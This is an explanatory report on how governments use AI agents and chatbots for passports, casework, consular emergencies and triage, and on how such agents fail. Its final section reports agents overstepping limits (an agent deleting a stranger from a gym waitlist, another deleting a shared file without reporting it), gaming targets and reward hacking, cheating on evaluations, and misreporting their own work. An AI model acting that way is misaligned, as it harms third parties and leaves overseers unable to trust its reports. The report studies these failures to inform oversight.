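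A less visible State Department project comes closer to automating passport decisions. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department told Congress in January 2026 that it was working to pilot a "rules-based adjudication module" to speed up low-risk applications under human oversight. Congress has asked for new tools to help decide renewals, on condition that human authorising officers remain. The module follows fixed rules, so it isn't an AI agent, and the department should find its results easier to explain than a language model's. But a badly written rule could do more harm than a chatbot's errors, because the department issued 27.3 million passports in the 2025 financial year. Even if the rules classed only a tenth of applications as low-risk, they would cover more than two million people a year.

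### Moving house in the UK

An August 2025 UK government press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, describes a plan for AI agents to fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for people at important points in their lives. The first trials would be in employment and skills, where an agent might help a young person choose a career or find an apprenticeship. If they succeeded, the government would try agents for other life events, such as moving house.

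The two examples carry very different risks. A young person can ignore poor career advice, which changes no official record. When someone moves house, the agent might update the address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and add them to the electoral roll in the right constituency. These are separate records, so the agent could update one and fail to update another. Someone who sees the new address on their licence may assume the rest is done and discover on election day that they can't vote. The agent would therefore need to report each change separately, and somebody would need to be able to correct one record without undoing the others.

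The government planned to spend six to twelve months building a prototype with an AI company, while keeping ownership of the product. Use of the agents would be optional. A national rollout could follow from late 2027, but only if the project passed an evaluation at every stage. The press release describes agentic AI as able to "reliably complete basic admin tasks", which is a strong claim to make before the trials meant to test it.

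### Sorting cases in US departments

The Technology Modernization Fund, which is paying for the State Department's agents, announced two other casework projects at the same time. In the larger one, the Department of Agriculture will spend $10 million to merge ten environmental review systems into one platform. Before the department supports a project, such as an irrigation system, these reviews examine how it would affect its surroundings. AI will identify the applications that qualify for the fastest type of review.

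Will reports that the fund expects the platform to process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time", where reviews used to take weeks or months. The fund also expects to save 1.8 million hours of labour a year, roughly the work of 865 full-time employees. The 78% applies only to fast-track applications, so its importance depends on how many applications the AI puts on that track.

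Choosing the track is a form of triage, and one of the two possible errors is harder to detect. If the software sends a harmless barn to the slow track, the farmer loses time and has reason to complain. If it sends a harmful drainage scheme to the fast track, the applicant has no reason to complain, and the neighbours downstream may learn of the mistake only after construction. Complaints are therefore a misleading measure of the error rate, and the department would do better to have specialists re-examine a random sample of fast-track approvals. Will mentions a promise of human review for the State and Transportation projects but none for this one, and an official could hardly study an application closely in near real time.

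It will also be hard to tell how much time the AI saves, because the department has separately merged its agencies' environmental rules into one set. Officials say that change has already shortened reviews by as much as 80%, according to RFD News' *USDA Finalizes NEPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals*. Comparing the new platform with the old waits of weeks or months would credit the AI with time saved by the rule change. A fair comparison would use review times under the new rules but without the platform.

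The Transportation Department's $3.8 million project will use AI to sort air passengers' complaints into categories, detect duplicates and help staff find public records. A person will review each automated decision. The fund expects staff to spot trends up to 80% faster and to answer records requests in as little as a quarter of the time they take now.

Putting a complaint in the wrong category should do limited harm. According to USDOT, the department's complaint system already passes each submission to the airline in real time, so the airline should receive it however the AI labels it. But regulators might miss a pattern if the software spread similar complaints across several categories. Duplicates need more care, because forty passengers from one cancelled flight may send nearly identical messages. If the software treated those messages as copies, a serious failure would look like a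 single complaint.

The Agriculture Department is also getting $52.3 million for a new payroll platform that the fund describes as built around AI and automation. The platform will help pay hundreds of thousands of federal employees. The description doesn't make clear what the AI will do, but a small payroll error repeats every month until someone corrects it.

### Plans for whole governments

Singapore has announced plans to use agents across its public sector and has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI reshaping diplomacy* (Vaswani, June 2026) mentions the plan but gives no deadline or results. Synapxe, the national health technology agency, intends to add an agent to the HealthHub app to make it easier for patients to book appointments. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has used an open-source AI tool to build himself a searchable database of speeches and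 transcripts. He says of its use, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

The American order is more binding because it applies to every federal agency, but an agency could comply by connecting its website to a chatbot without giving any software the power to act. The number of transactions people complete through America.gov, and the number staff later have to correct, would therefore be a better measure of how far the US government has moved to agents than the number of connected agencies.

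### Which systems act without prior approval?

Of these services, only Diia.AI appears to issue official documents to the public without an official approving each one first. Its certificates draw on existing information, and nothing the ministry has announced suggests that the agent can change the registers. America.gov files nothing on its own, and a passport agent reviews every application in the new pilot. The Transportation Department promises that a person will review each automated decision, but does not explicitly say that the review will happen before the decision takes effect.

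The Agriculture Department's platform could become the second exception, depending on whether an official signs off on fast-track applications. The UK's agents would go further than Diia.AI if they updated addresses directly, because they would be changing records that other decisions rely on. Among the foreign ministry systems, the FCDO's mailbox tool already creates case records before staff check them, but those records are only internal.

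## Can AI be relied on in an emergency?

AI can help staff find urgent cases sooner, but the evidence so far does not support letting it decide alone who has to wait. In an emergency, many people ask for help at once, often in distress and over damaged networks, and the right answer can change within hours. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in routine work such as issuing passports, where people can usually try again the next day. Someone who misses the last flight before an airport closes may be stuck in a war zone.

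### The Middle East crisis of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones across the region. Airports closed, and airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights, according to The Intercept's *DOGE Cuts Left U.S. Unable to Help Americans Stranded in Iran War* (2026). Canada's emergency centre took nearly 1,400 calls a day at the peak. By 11 March this had fallen to just over 400, and callers were asking less about assisted departures and more about travel documents, according to the Government of Canada's *Update on the situation in the Middle East* (2026). *Latest information on consular assistance to Slovenian citizens in the Middle East* (2026), from Slovenia's Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs, reported about 1,000 Slovenians in the region on 3 March, with more of them becoming stranded by the hour.

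The US State Department generally cannot tell how many Americans are in a country because enrolment in its alert service is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisting and Evacuating U.S. Citizens Abroad During International Crises* (2026). One press estimate put the number of Americans across the region at up to a million.

The department gave those Americans conflicting advice. On 28 February it told them to exercise increased caution. On 2 March Mora Namdar, the assistant secretary for consular affairs, posted on X that they should "DEPART NOW" by commercial transport, and the department's alert covered 16 countries and territories. People in the region could not tell whether the post was formal policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sows Confusion Urging Citizens to Flee Mideast Over War* (2026). Two days later the formal advisories for six of those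 countries, including Israel and the United Arab Emirates, were still only at "reconsider travel" (The Washington Times, 2026).

The department had also published a hotline number, and on 3 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio told stranded Americans to call it. Callers heard a recording that said, "Please do not rely on the U.S. government for assisted departure or evacuation", and that there were no US evacuation points. According to The Express Tribune's *Americans stranded in Middle East told not to rely on US evacuation* (2026), it also told callers to keep checking the embassy's website. The department announced the same day that it was arranging charter flights from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Late that evening, it reportedly added to the recording that the United States was committed to helping Americans leave.

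The recording was an ordinary automated message, not AI, and it may have been accurate when it was recorded. But a caller in Dubai who believed it on 3 March could have given up on a charter flight the department was arranging from the UAE. Nobody has published a count of people who did.

A chatbot giving out disaster information could do the same harm. Drawing on official statements that day, it would have found one urging caution, one urging immediate departure, one ruling out help and one offering flights. Somebody in the department had to decide which statement was current and withdraw the others, so a better language model would not have solved the problem. Officials would need to rewrite the pre-approved answers in the UK's enquiry service just as quickly.

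In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 5 May, the State Department (2026) said that more than 120,000 Americans had returned from the region since 28 February. It said it had evacuated "thousands" on more than 60 charter flights and by ground transport, so most of the 120,000 evidently came home some other way. The letter says the department regularly updates its information so that Americans can make informed decisions, but does not mention the recording.

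Staffing may have mattered as much as technology. The Intercept reports that job cuts in July 2025 removed 102 people from the Bureau of Consular Affairs, including its entire rapid-response team. The State Department denied that the cuts harmed its response.

Other ministries describe familiar tools. Thailand directed its citizens to embassy hotlines and a consular app, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand urges citizens to follow embassy advice as Middle East conflict persists* (2026). Kim Loan's *Vietnamese embassies formulate consular protection system for Vietnamese citizens in Middle East* (2026) reports that Vietnam's embassies opened online registration for people who wanted to leave. These accounts do not mention AI, but that does not rule out its use. British travellers, for example, may well have used the UK's enquiry service. Still, the accounts provide no evidence of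 how AI performs in a consular crisis. The closest evidence comes from ambulance services.

### AI in emergency calls

Ambulance dispatchers also have to rank emergencies by urgency from a few sentences, and EU law treats software that does this as high-risk. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials, which compare similar cases with and without the software.

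The first trial, in Denmark, tested software that alerted dispatchers to a suspected cardiac arrest. It detected 85% of the arrests, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. Dispatchers who received alerts recognised 93.1% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no faster either. The software may have mostly detected arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway.

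A Swedish trial tested software in a situation more like a consular crisis, when patients outnumber the available ambulances. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,245 such moments, all involving patients whom a nurse had already rated as low priority. In about half of them, chosen at random, the dispatcher saw which patient the software rated most at risk. The first ambulance went to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it.

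Choosing at random would have scored 55.7% in the Swedish trial, partly because ties counted as correct. The software therefore improved the dispatchers' score by almost as much as their own judgement had improved on chance. Dispatchers using the software also seemed to decide faster, taking a median of 96 seconds to send an ambulance instead of 202. But the main result is of borderline statistical significance, and Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

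Dispatchers followed the software about 81% of the time. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of the choices would have been right if dispatchers had always followed it. This is the best argument in these studies for giving software more authority, but it applies only to patients for whom a mistake was less likely to be fatal.

Missed cases are a bigger concern in a Norwegian study of stroke calls. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, trained a model on call recordings and patients' medical histories. In 2,980 calls, it missed 133 of 684 strokes and raised 468 false alarms. Strokes made up 23% of the calls, a far higher share than a dispatch centre would normally see, so more of the model's alerts would be false in real use. The study does not compare the model with human operators on the same calls.

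Human dispatchers raise many false alarms too. Leto, Farbu and colleagues found in *Evaluating stroke recognition and time metrics in Emergency Dispatch* that 86% of the 8,259 patients admitted through dispatch in western Norway with a suspected stroke turned out not to have one. Ambulance services accept this because a missed stroke is much worse than a wasted journey. Software should be compared with that record rather than expected to make no mistakes.

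### Medical chatbots

The most widely reported test of a medical chatbot examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) used 60 cases written for the study, each varied in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's sex or adding a relative's opinion. The chatbot had to choose one of four recommendations, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

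The chatbot missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses (52%), but this rate does not apply to emergencies in general. All 64 responses came from four cases involving two conditions, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the chatbot missed none. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses about non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

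OpenAI said the study did not reflect typical use, according to Digital Watch. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested six other models on the same four emergency cases. With the original instructions, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When the cases read like a patient's own message, the models under-rated 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter.

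All the free-text "misses" advised same-day care, which the scorers had to fit into the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers were also conditional. For example, they advised going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. That can be reasonable in a conversation, because the patient can take the reading and reply. In a war zone, the connection may fail before the second message, so the first answer needs to include what to do if the person can't write back.

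Irrelevant details can also change a chatbot's response. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results. Reassurance from family or friends shifted its advice in borderline cases. A consular service would face a similar problem when a traveller is worried but her brother writes that she is probably fine.

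Tests of other models give very different results depending on the task:

- Respiratory questions: ChatGPT-5.5 under-rated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*.
- Urology cases: six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. Half the cases needed immediate care, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.
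- Real hospital patients: the best of seven models matched the doctors' urgency rating for 61.7% of 39,375 patients in Greece, according to *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than the ones named here and probably make fewer mistakes on written cases. Whether they handle changing information well is less certain. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which models rated urgency at five points during a nurse's conversation with a patient. The ratings did not improve after the patient's opening complaint, even though the models had more evidence. In a consular crisis, a message that begins with a lost passport may later mention that the writer has run out of insulin.

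Written guidelines seem to make AI more reliable. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone triage system that selects a guideline used by nurses and works through its questions. The system was right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model without the guideline. The developers tested their own system, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. A foreign ministry would also have to write such guidelines before a crisis and keep them current during it.

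Reports from actual use are less alarming than some of the test results. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found rates of 2% to 17.2% for under-triage and 8% to 29% for over-triage. None of the studies it covered reported a serious injury or death attributable to the AI. But family doctors see few patients in immediate danger, so these findings are weak evidence of how AI would perform on a consular hotline during an air raid.

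### Sorting 10,000 messages

In a hypothetical case, a foreign ministry has 10,000 messages waiting after an attack, 200 of them from people in immediate danger. Software with such error rates detects 95% of the urgent messages, finding 190 and missing ten. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, raising 980 false alarms. Staff then have 1,170 flagged messages to read, of which about 16% are urgent, close to the share of correct alerts in the Danish trial.

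Flagging messages is still useful with five false alarms for every real emergency, because one in six flagged messages is urgent, compared with one in 50 when staff read messages in order of arrival. The table assumes that staff read 100 messages an hour and that urgent ones are spread evenly through the queue.

| | Order of arrival | Flagged messages first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages read in the first 12 hours | about 24 | 190 |
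| Average wait for the 190 detected | 50 hours | about 6 hours |
| Average wait for the 10 missed | 50 hours | about 56 hours |

Sorting cuts the average wait for people in danger from 50 hours to about eight, so refusing to use the software would also lead to deaths if waiting is dangerous. But sorting makes things worse for the ten people the software misses. If one of them wrote first, staff would read her message within a minute without sorting, but only after almost 12 hours with it. If staff treat unflagged messages as safe, they may never read it.

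Spot checks would not help much. If staff read 100 unflagged messages at random, they would have about an 11% chance of finding any of the ten. It would be better to let senders mark themselves as in danger, and to run a simple search for words such as "bleeding" or "insulin" alongside the model. The software should also re-rank the whole queue whenever a sender writes again or the ministry learns of a new attack, because a routine message may become urgent within hours.

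The assumed accuracy may also be too high. If the software had the same error rates as the Norwegian stroke model, it would miss about 39 of the 200 people and flag about 2,160 messages, of which only 7% would be urgent. Sorting messages would still work better on average than handling them in order of arrival, but a ministry would have to accept many more missed cases. The ministry should measure the error rates on its own past messages before a crisis.

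### Translation, duplicates and drafts

Using AI to translate messages, group duplicate requests or draft replies seems safer than using it to rank people, because a member of staff still reads the result. That review is less effective at catching translation errors, since the reader usually cannot check the translation against the original.

A 911 centre in Ohio advertises machine translation in 55 languages for its text service. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a September 2025 visit with colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali, which found problems with both languages. The system was designed for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people rarely text in it, and everyday spellings and dialect words caused errors. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and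 one of the visitors did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and no human translator checked the output, even afterwards. People who texted were not told that a machine was translating their messages, so they had no reason to use simpler words. Machine translation is still useful when no interpreter is available, but the centre already provided interpreters for voice calls. A ministry should test translation on real text messages from its own citizens and their families, and put callers through to an interpreter when it can.

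Grouping duplicates can save a lot of reading, because several relatives may write about the same person. The software should link their messages without deleting or hiding any, since only one may include the person's current address. Drafting is the easiest of these tasks to supervise. An official who knows the latest travel advice can correct a draft before sending it, if there is time to read it properly. Officials are likely to become more prone to automation bias as the queue grows.

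Letting a language model handle the call itself is a bigger step. Lee and colleagues describe a system that simulated conversations between dispatchers and callers. Doctors judged its advice appropriate in 91% of the simulated cases. The result is promising for training dispatchers, but inappropriate advice in about one case in eleven would be hard to justify on a live emergency line.

### Japan's location app

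Governments may need more sensitive data to help people faster in an emergency. Japan's foreign ministry is developing a smartphone app that would use GPS to locate Japanese nationals abroad, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Developing GPS-Based App to Locate Nationals Overseas*. The ministry aims to start using it in the 2027 fiscal year. Embassy staff currently check on people by phone, which is difficult where mobile signals are weak or absent. The app should be able to track locations in areas with poor reception, and the ministry is considering using it to ask people whether they are safe.

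Such an app would address the American problem of not knowing who is in a country. It could also tell an embassy which citizens are within reach of a particular evacuation bus, so that people under fire wouldn't have to describe where they are. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the app will use AI, but an agent could later use the same data to rank people or assign them to flights.

A live map of a country's citizens in a war zone would also be useful to kidnappers or a hostile army. The ministry plans to access locations only with users' consent, but consent given at an airport months earlier is a weak basis for continuous tracking. Collecting precise locations only during a declared emergency and deleting them afterwards would be safer, although a network may fail before a phone can send its first position.

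The app could also distort who gets help. People who have no smartphone or refuse to share their location would be missing from the map. A person whose battery has died would look the same as one who ignored the safety message. If software gives priority to people with a confirmed location, those hardest to reach could be helped last. Staff should treat silence from a dangerous area as a reason to look for someone.

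### When the system fails

Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the power to override the software. They also call for fixed procedures for system interruptions, incomplete audio, disagreement between staff and software, and low-confidence predictions.

Passing cases to staff only when a chatbot reports low confidence may not work. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency. Under that rule, none of those 23 cases would have reached staff. It would be safer to use triggers that don't depend on the chatbot's stated confidence, such as a mention of an injury, a second message from the same person or a request to speak to someone.

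If the whole system goes down, staff need a copy of the queue that they can open without it, and enough colleagues to work through the queue. If each call lasted ten minutes, Canada's peak of 1,400 calls a day would take about 233 hours of talking, or about 29 eight-hour shifts. A ministry can plan for that by keeping trained people on call, but it cannot train them once the emergency has begun.

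Automated messages also need a fallback, whether they come from a chatbot or a recording. Each should have a named official responsible for it and an expiry time. Once it expires, the system should connect callers to a person or, if nobody is free, tell them when an official last checked the information. With a six-hour limit, someone would have had to reread the State Department's hotline message several times on 3 March.

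## How do AI agents go wrong in administrative work?

AI agents can fail at routine office work even without an attack or emergency. They may rely on false or outdated information, take actions nobody asked for, meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or make small errors that add up over many steps. False answers have the longest public record because government chatbots were already giving them in 2023, before agents were common.

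### False and outdated answers

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules, as part of a digital services project called MyCity. The chatbot wrongly told them that some illegal practices were allowed. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

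The city had meant the chatbot to draw on its own websites, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Connecting a model to official pages makes it less likely to invent facts, but the search software may still fetch the wrong passage, or the model may contradict the right one. Quartz reports that the answer about tips cited the city's own payroll and tip information. A link like that makes an answer look as if someone has checked it, and a busy café owner may never open it.

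Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot online after journalists exposed its errors. The city improved some answers, seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, and added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. The warning made little sense on a service meant to tell people what the law requires. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 while looking for budget savings, and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The Markup puts the reported cost of building the chatbot's foundations at nearly $600,000.

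Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven commercial AI services, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with questions taken word for word from popular Google searches. None was a government system. NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

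Accuracy varied more by service than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Even if Anthropic is right, the result matters to governments because an agency that builds its own service will usually use the developer interface too, and would then have to supply and test its own safeguards.

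ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules are difficult for a language model because they differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Much of the text a model learned from is therefore correct for another place or another year. Consular rules pose the same problem, since they differ by country and can change overnight. The seven services also did worse in Spanish, refusing, failing or returning an error for 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that accuracy was improving, but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

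A false answer does more damage when an agent acts on it than when a chatbot gives it to a person. An applicant who gets last year's passport fee from a chatbot may notice the right one on the payment page. But an agent that checks applications against last year's fee may reject everyone who paid the correct amount, and they will see only a rejection. Journalists found MyCity's errors by asking it questions, but outsiders can't question an agent they can reach only through a form. Fees, deadlines and eligibility limits therefore belong in a table that an official maintains and conventional software reads, so that the model never has to supply them.

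### Actions nobody asked for

The Government of Canada describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent sorts enquiries and drafts replies. Staff intend it only to draft, but during a surge in demand it begins closing cases once it has drafted the replies, so some people get incomplete help and employees have to reopen their files.

In the Canadian scenario, the ticketing software automatically marks a case as resolved after certain reply and routing actions, unless someone has prevented it. The agent can therefore close a case even without access to a "close" tool, so whoever sets its permissions has to find out what else each permitted action triggers. The guide recommends that the agent pause itself and alert staff if it triggers a closure, and that staff test the reopening procedure beforehand.

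A surge also makes this failure harder to see. The queue shrinks and the average handling time falls, which looks like good news to a manager. A traveller who has lost her passport may wait two days for an answer before learning that her case is closed, and a new enquiry could put her at the back of the queue.

In an incident that came to light in Australia in August 2026, a man named Andrew, who works at an AI company, was using an agent to book fitness classes. The agent ran on software called OpenClaw, connected to Claude. It first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent about moving up. It replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this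 by removing the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

He asked the agent to undo the change. "Bad news – I can't add them back," it answered, according to Cyber Daily.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says Andrew asked the agent to move him up, while The Next Web says he wanted to know whether it could. Neither version includes a request to remove anyone, but the difference matters for office software because officials constantly ask questions such as "could we get her an earlier appointment?" An agent that tests the answer on the live system may cancel someone else's appointment. A practice copy of the booking system would have given Andrew's agent the same information without affecting the stranger.

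The gym's software was also flawed, since it should have rejected the cancellation whoever sent it. Many government systems rely on staff not to misuse their access. An official who can cancel any appointment knows not to do it for a friend, but an agent with the same login has no such restraint unless someone builds it in.

It is hard to establish how often agents overstep. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users have reported on public websites. Software classified 43% of them as overeagerness, the largest category, and rated 3.4% of all incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a routine task. The collection shows what can happen but not how often, because nobody counted the tasks that went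 well.

### Meeting a target while defeating its purpose

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) regards the gym incident, in which Andrew got the better place in the queue that he wanted, as a warning about specification gaming. This happens when an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user wanted.

In casework, the objective is often a performance target. Suppose a passport office instructs an agent to resolve 95% of lost-passport cases within two days, and the case system counts a case as resolved when its status changes. The agent could meet the target by helping travellers faster. It could also meet the target but leave travellers without passports, by sending a standard reply and closing the file, asking everyone for one more document if that pauses the two-day count, or rejecting incomplete applications and inviting people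 to apply again, which turns one slow case into two fast ones.

Officials under pressure game targets in the same way, but an agent can do it in thousands of files before anyone notices, and it won't tell colleagues informally, as an official might. The office could make gaming harder by measuring something closer to its purpose, such as the share of travellers who had a valid document before their departure date, and by counting reopened cases and repeat applications.

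The related term "reward hacking" comes from model training, in which developers reward a model for results that pass an automatic check. Whatever passes becomes more likely, including tricks the developers never considered. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent" and notes that it is hard to measure because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it.

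The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched publicly on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates at the other end of the range of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

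These figures are good evidence that the choice of model matters. The supplier's name is a poor guide, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. America.gov runs on Grok and Gemini models, so which versions it uses would matter a great deal if the site began filing applications. Ministries that want to keep data on their own servers may face a harder choice, because they often need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

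The tracker's scores can't be used to predict how often an agent would cheat in a passport office. Twenty-five scenarios in 11 test environments are a small sample of office work, and a real case may offer more opportunities to cheat than a scenario, or none. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate on these tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also counts a trivial lapse, such as a skipped formatting check, the same as a deleted case file. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a second tester would be useful. A ministry could use the same method by planting tempting shortcuts in a copy of its own case system and counting how often the agent takes them.

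Several times in 2026, AI models being tested entered real outside systems or took other unauthorised actions online, including in a UK safety evaluation that Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

Forbidding cheating reduces it, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cyber security tasks. Instructions that listed prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

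Asking an agent afterwards what it did is also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cyber security tasks. The models did not consistently admit this when asked, and less than half the time did they describe what they had done as wrong. The institute expects successful cheating to be especially dangerous where success is hard to verify. Much casework is hard to verify, because a wrongly closed file looks just like a properly resolved one.

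Rates appear lower in real use but are still troubling. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Similarly, an AI agent in a consulate might drop two passengers it couldn't reach from a list of 40, then report that it had notified all 40. At 2%, an office with 10,000 cases a year would get about 200 false reports of success, although the rate in office work may be higher or lower than in programming.

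### Small errors over many steps

An agent can also fail simply because a task is long, even without a false rule, forbidden action or shortcut. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody corrects errors, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, the chance over 20 steps is about 82%.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
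|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A lost-passport case could easily involve 20 steps, including searching for the record, comparing the details, reading the police report, checking the fee and updating several systems. If an agent were 99% reliable at each step, it would complete about 82% of cases without a mistake. An office with 10,000 such cases a year would then have about 1,800 with at least one mistake. Reaching the 98% that METR gave as a threshold for some critical tasks would require about 99.9% reliability at every step.

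Real workflows can do better than this, mainly because people or software correct errors along the way. If simple checks catch and fix four in five mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing a 20-step case with no uncorrected errors rises to 96%. Many of these checks need only conventional software, which can confirm that a passport number exists, that it belongs to someone with the applicant's date of birth and that the fee has arrived.

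The calculation also overstates the share of cases with errors if a few confusing files cause nearly all the mistakes, for example because the applicant has changed her name twice or the police report is illegible. In the extreme case, every step goes wrong in 1% of files and no step goes wrong in the rest. Each step is still 99% reliable, but 99% of cases have no errors. An office that can recognise the confusing files in advance can send them to an official.

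An agent that completes 99% of steps correctly on tidy test cases can do worse on real ones. If its accuracy fell to 98% per step, a drop that would be easy to overlook in a small trial, only 67% of 20-step cases would be free of errors. Checks help less if the same model performs them, since it may misread the document the same way twice.

The calculation also doesn't measure how serious the errors are. If the agent opens the wrong person's record at step three, it may carry out the remaining 17 steps perfectly, but on the wrong person. That counts as one error, and the log shows 19 successes, but a stranger has lost her passport and the traveller still doesn't have one. An office therefore gains more from checking identity carefully at the start than from checking the postal address as carefully at the end, unless the new passport will be sent to that address.

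### Do people make fewer mistakes?

A human official who gets 99% of steps right and never checks their work would also finish only 82% of 20-step cases without an error. In practice, officials do check, for example by noticing that the woman in the photograph can't be 80 years old or by asking a colleague. Agents can revise their work too, so a test is needed to show whether officials or agents correct more of their errors.

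Few of the studies here allow a direct comparison between AI and human staff. The voting test, for example, gives no error rate for election office staff answering the same questions. The nearest human figures come from the emergency dispatch studies, in which people also missed cardiac arrests and raised many false alarms about strokes. But those people were making quick judgements by phone, and an official with several hours to review a file should do better.

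Canada's guide suggests that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand so that the office can compare the results. It is also worth comparing results on closed cases before launch. An office that treats the old human decision as the right answer will count every disagreement as the agent's mistake. A second official who doesn't know which result came from the software should therefore settle the disagreements and record how much harm each error would have done.

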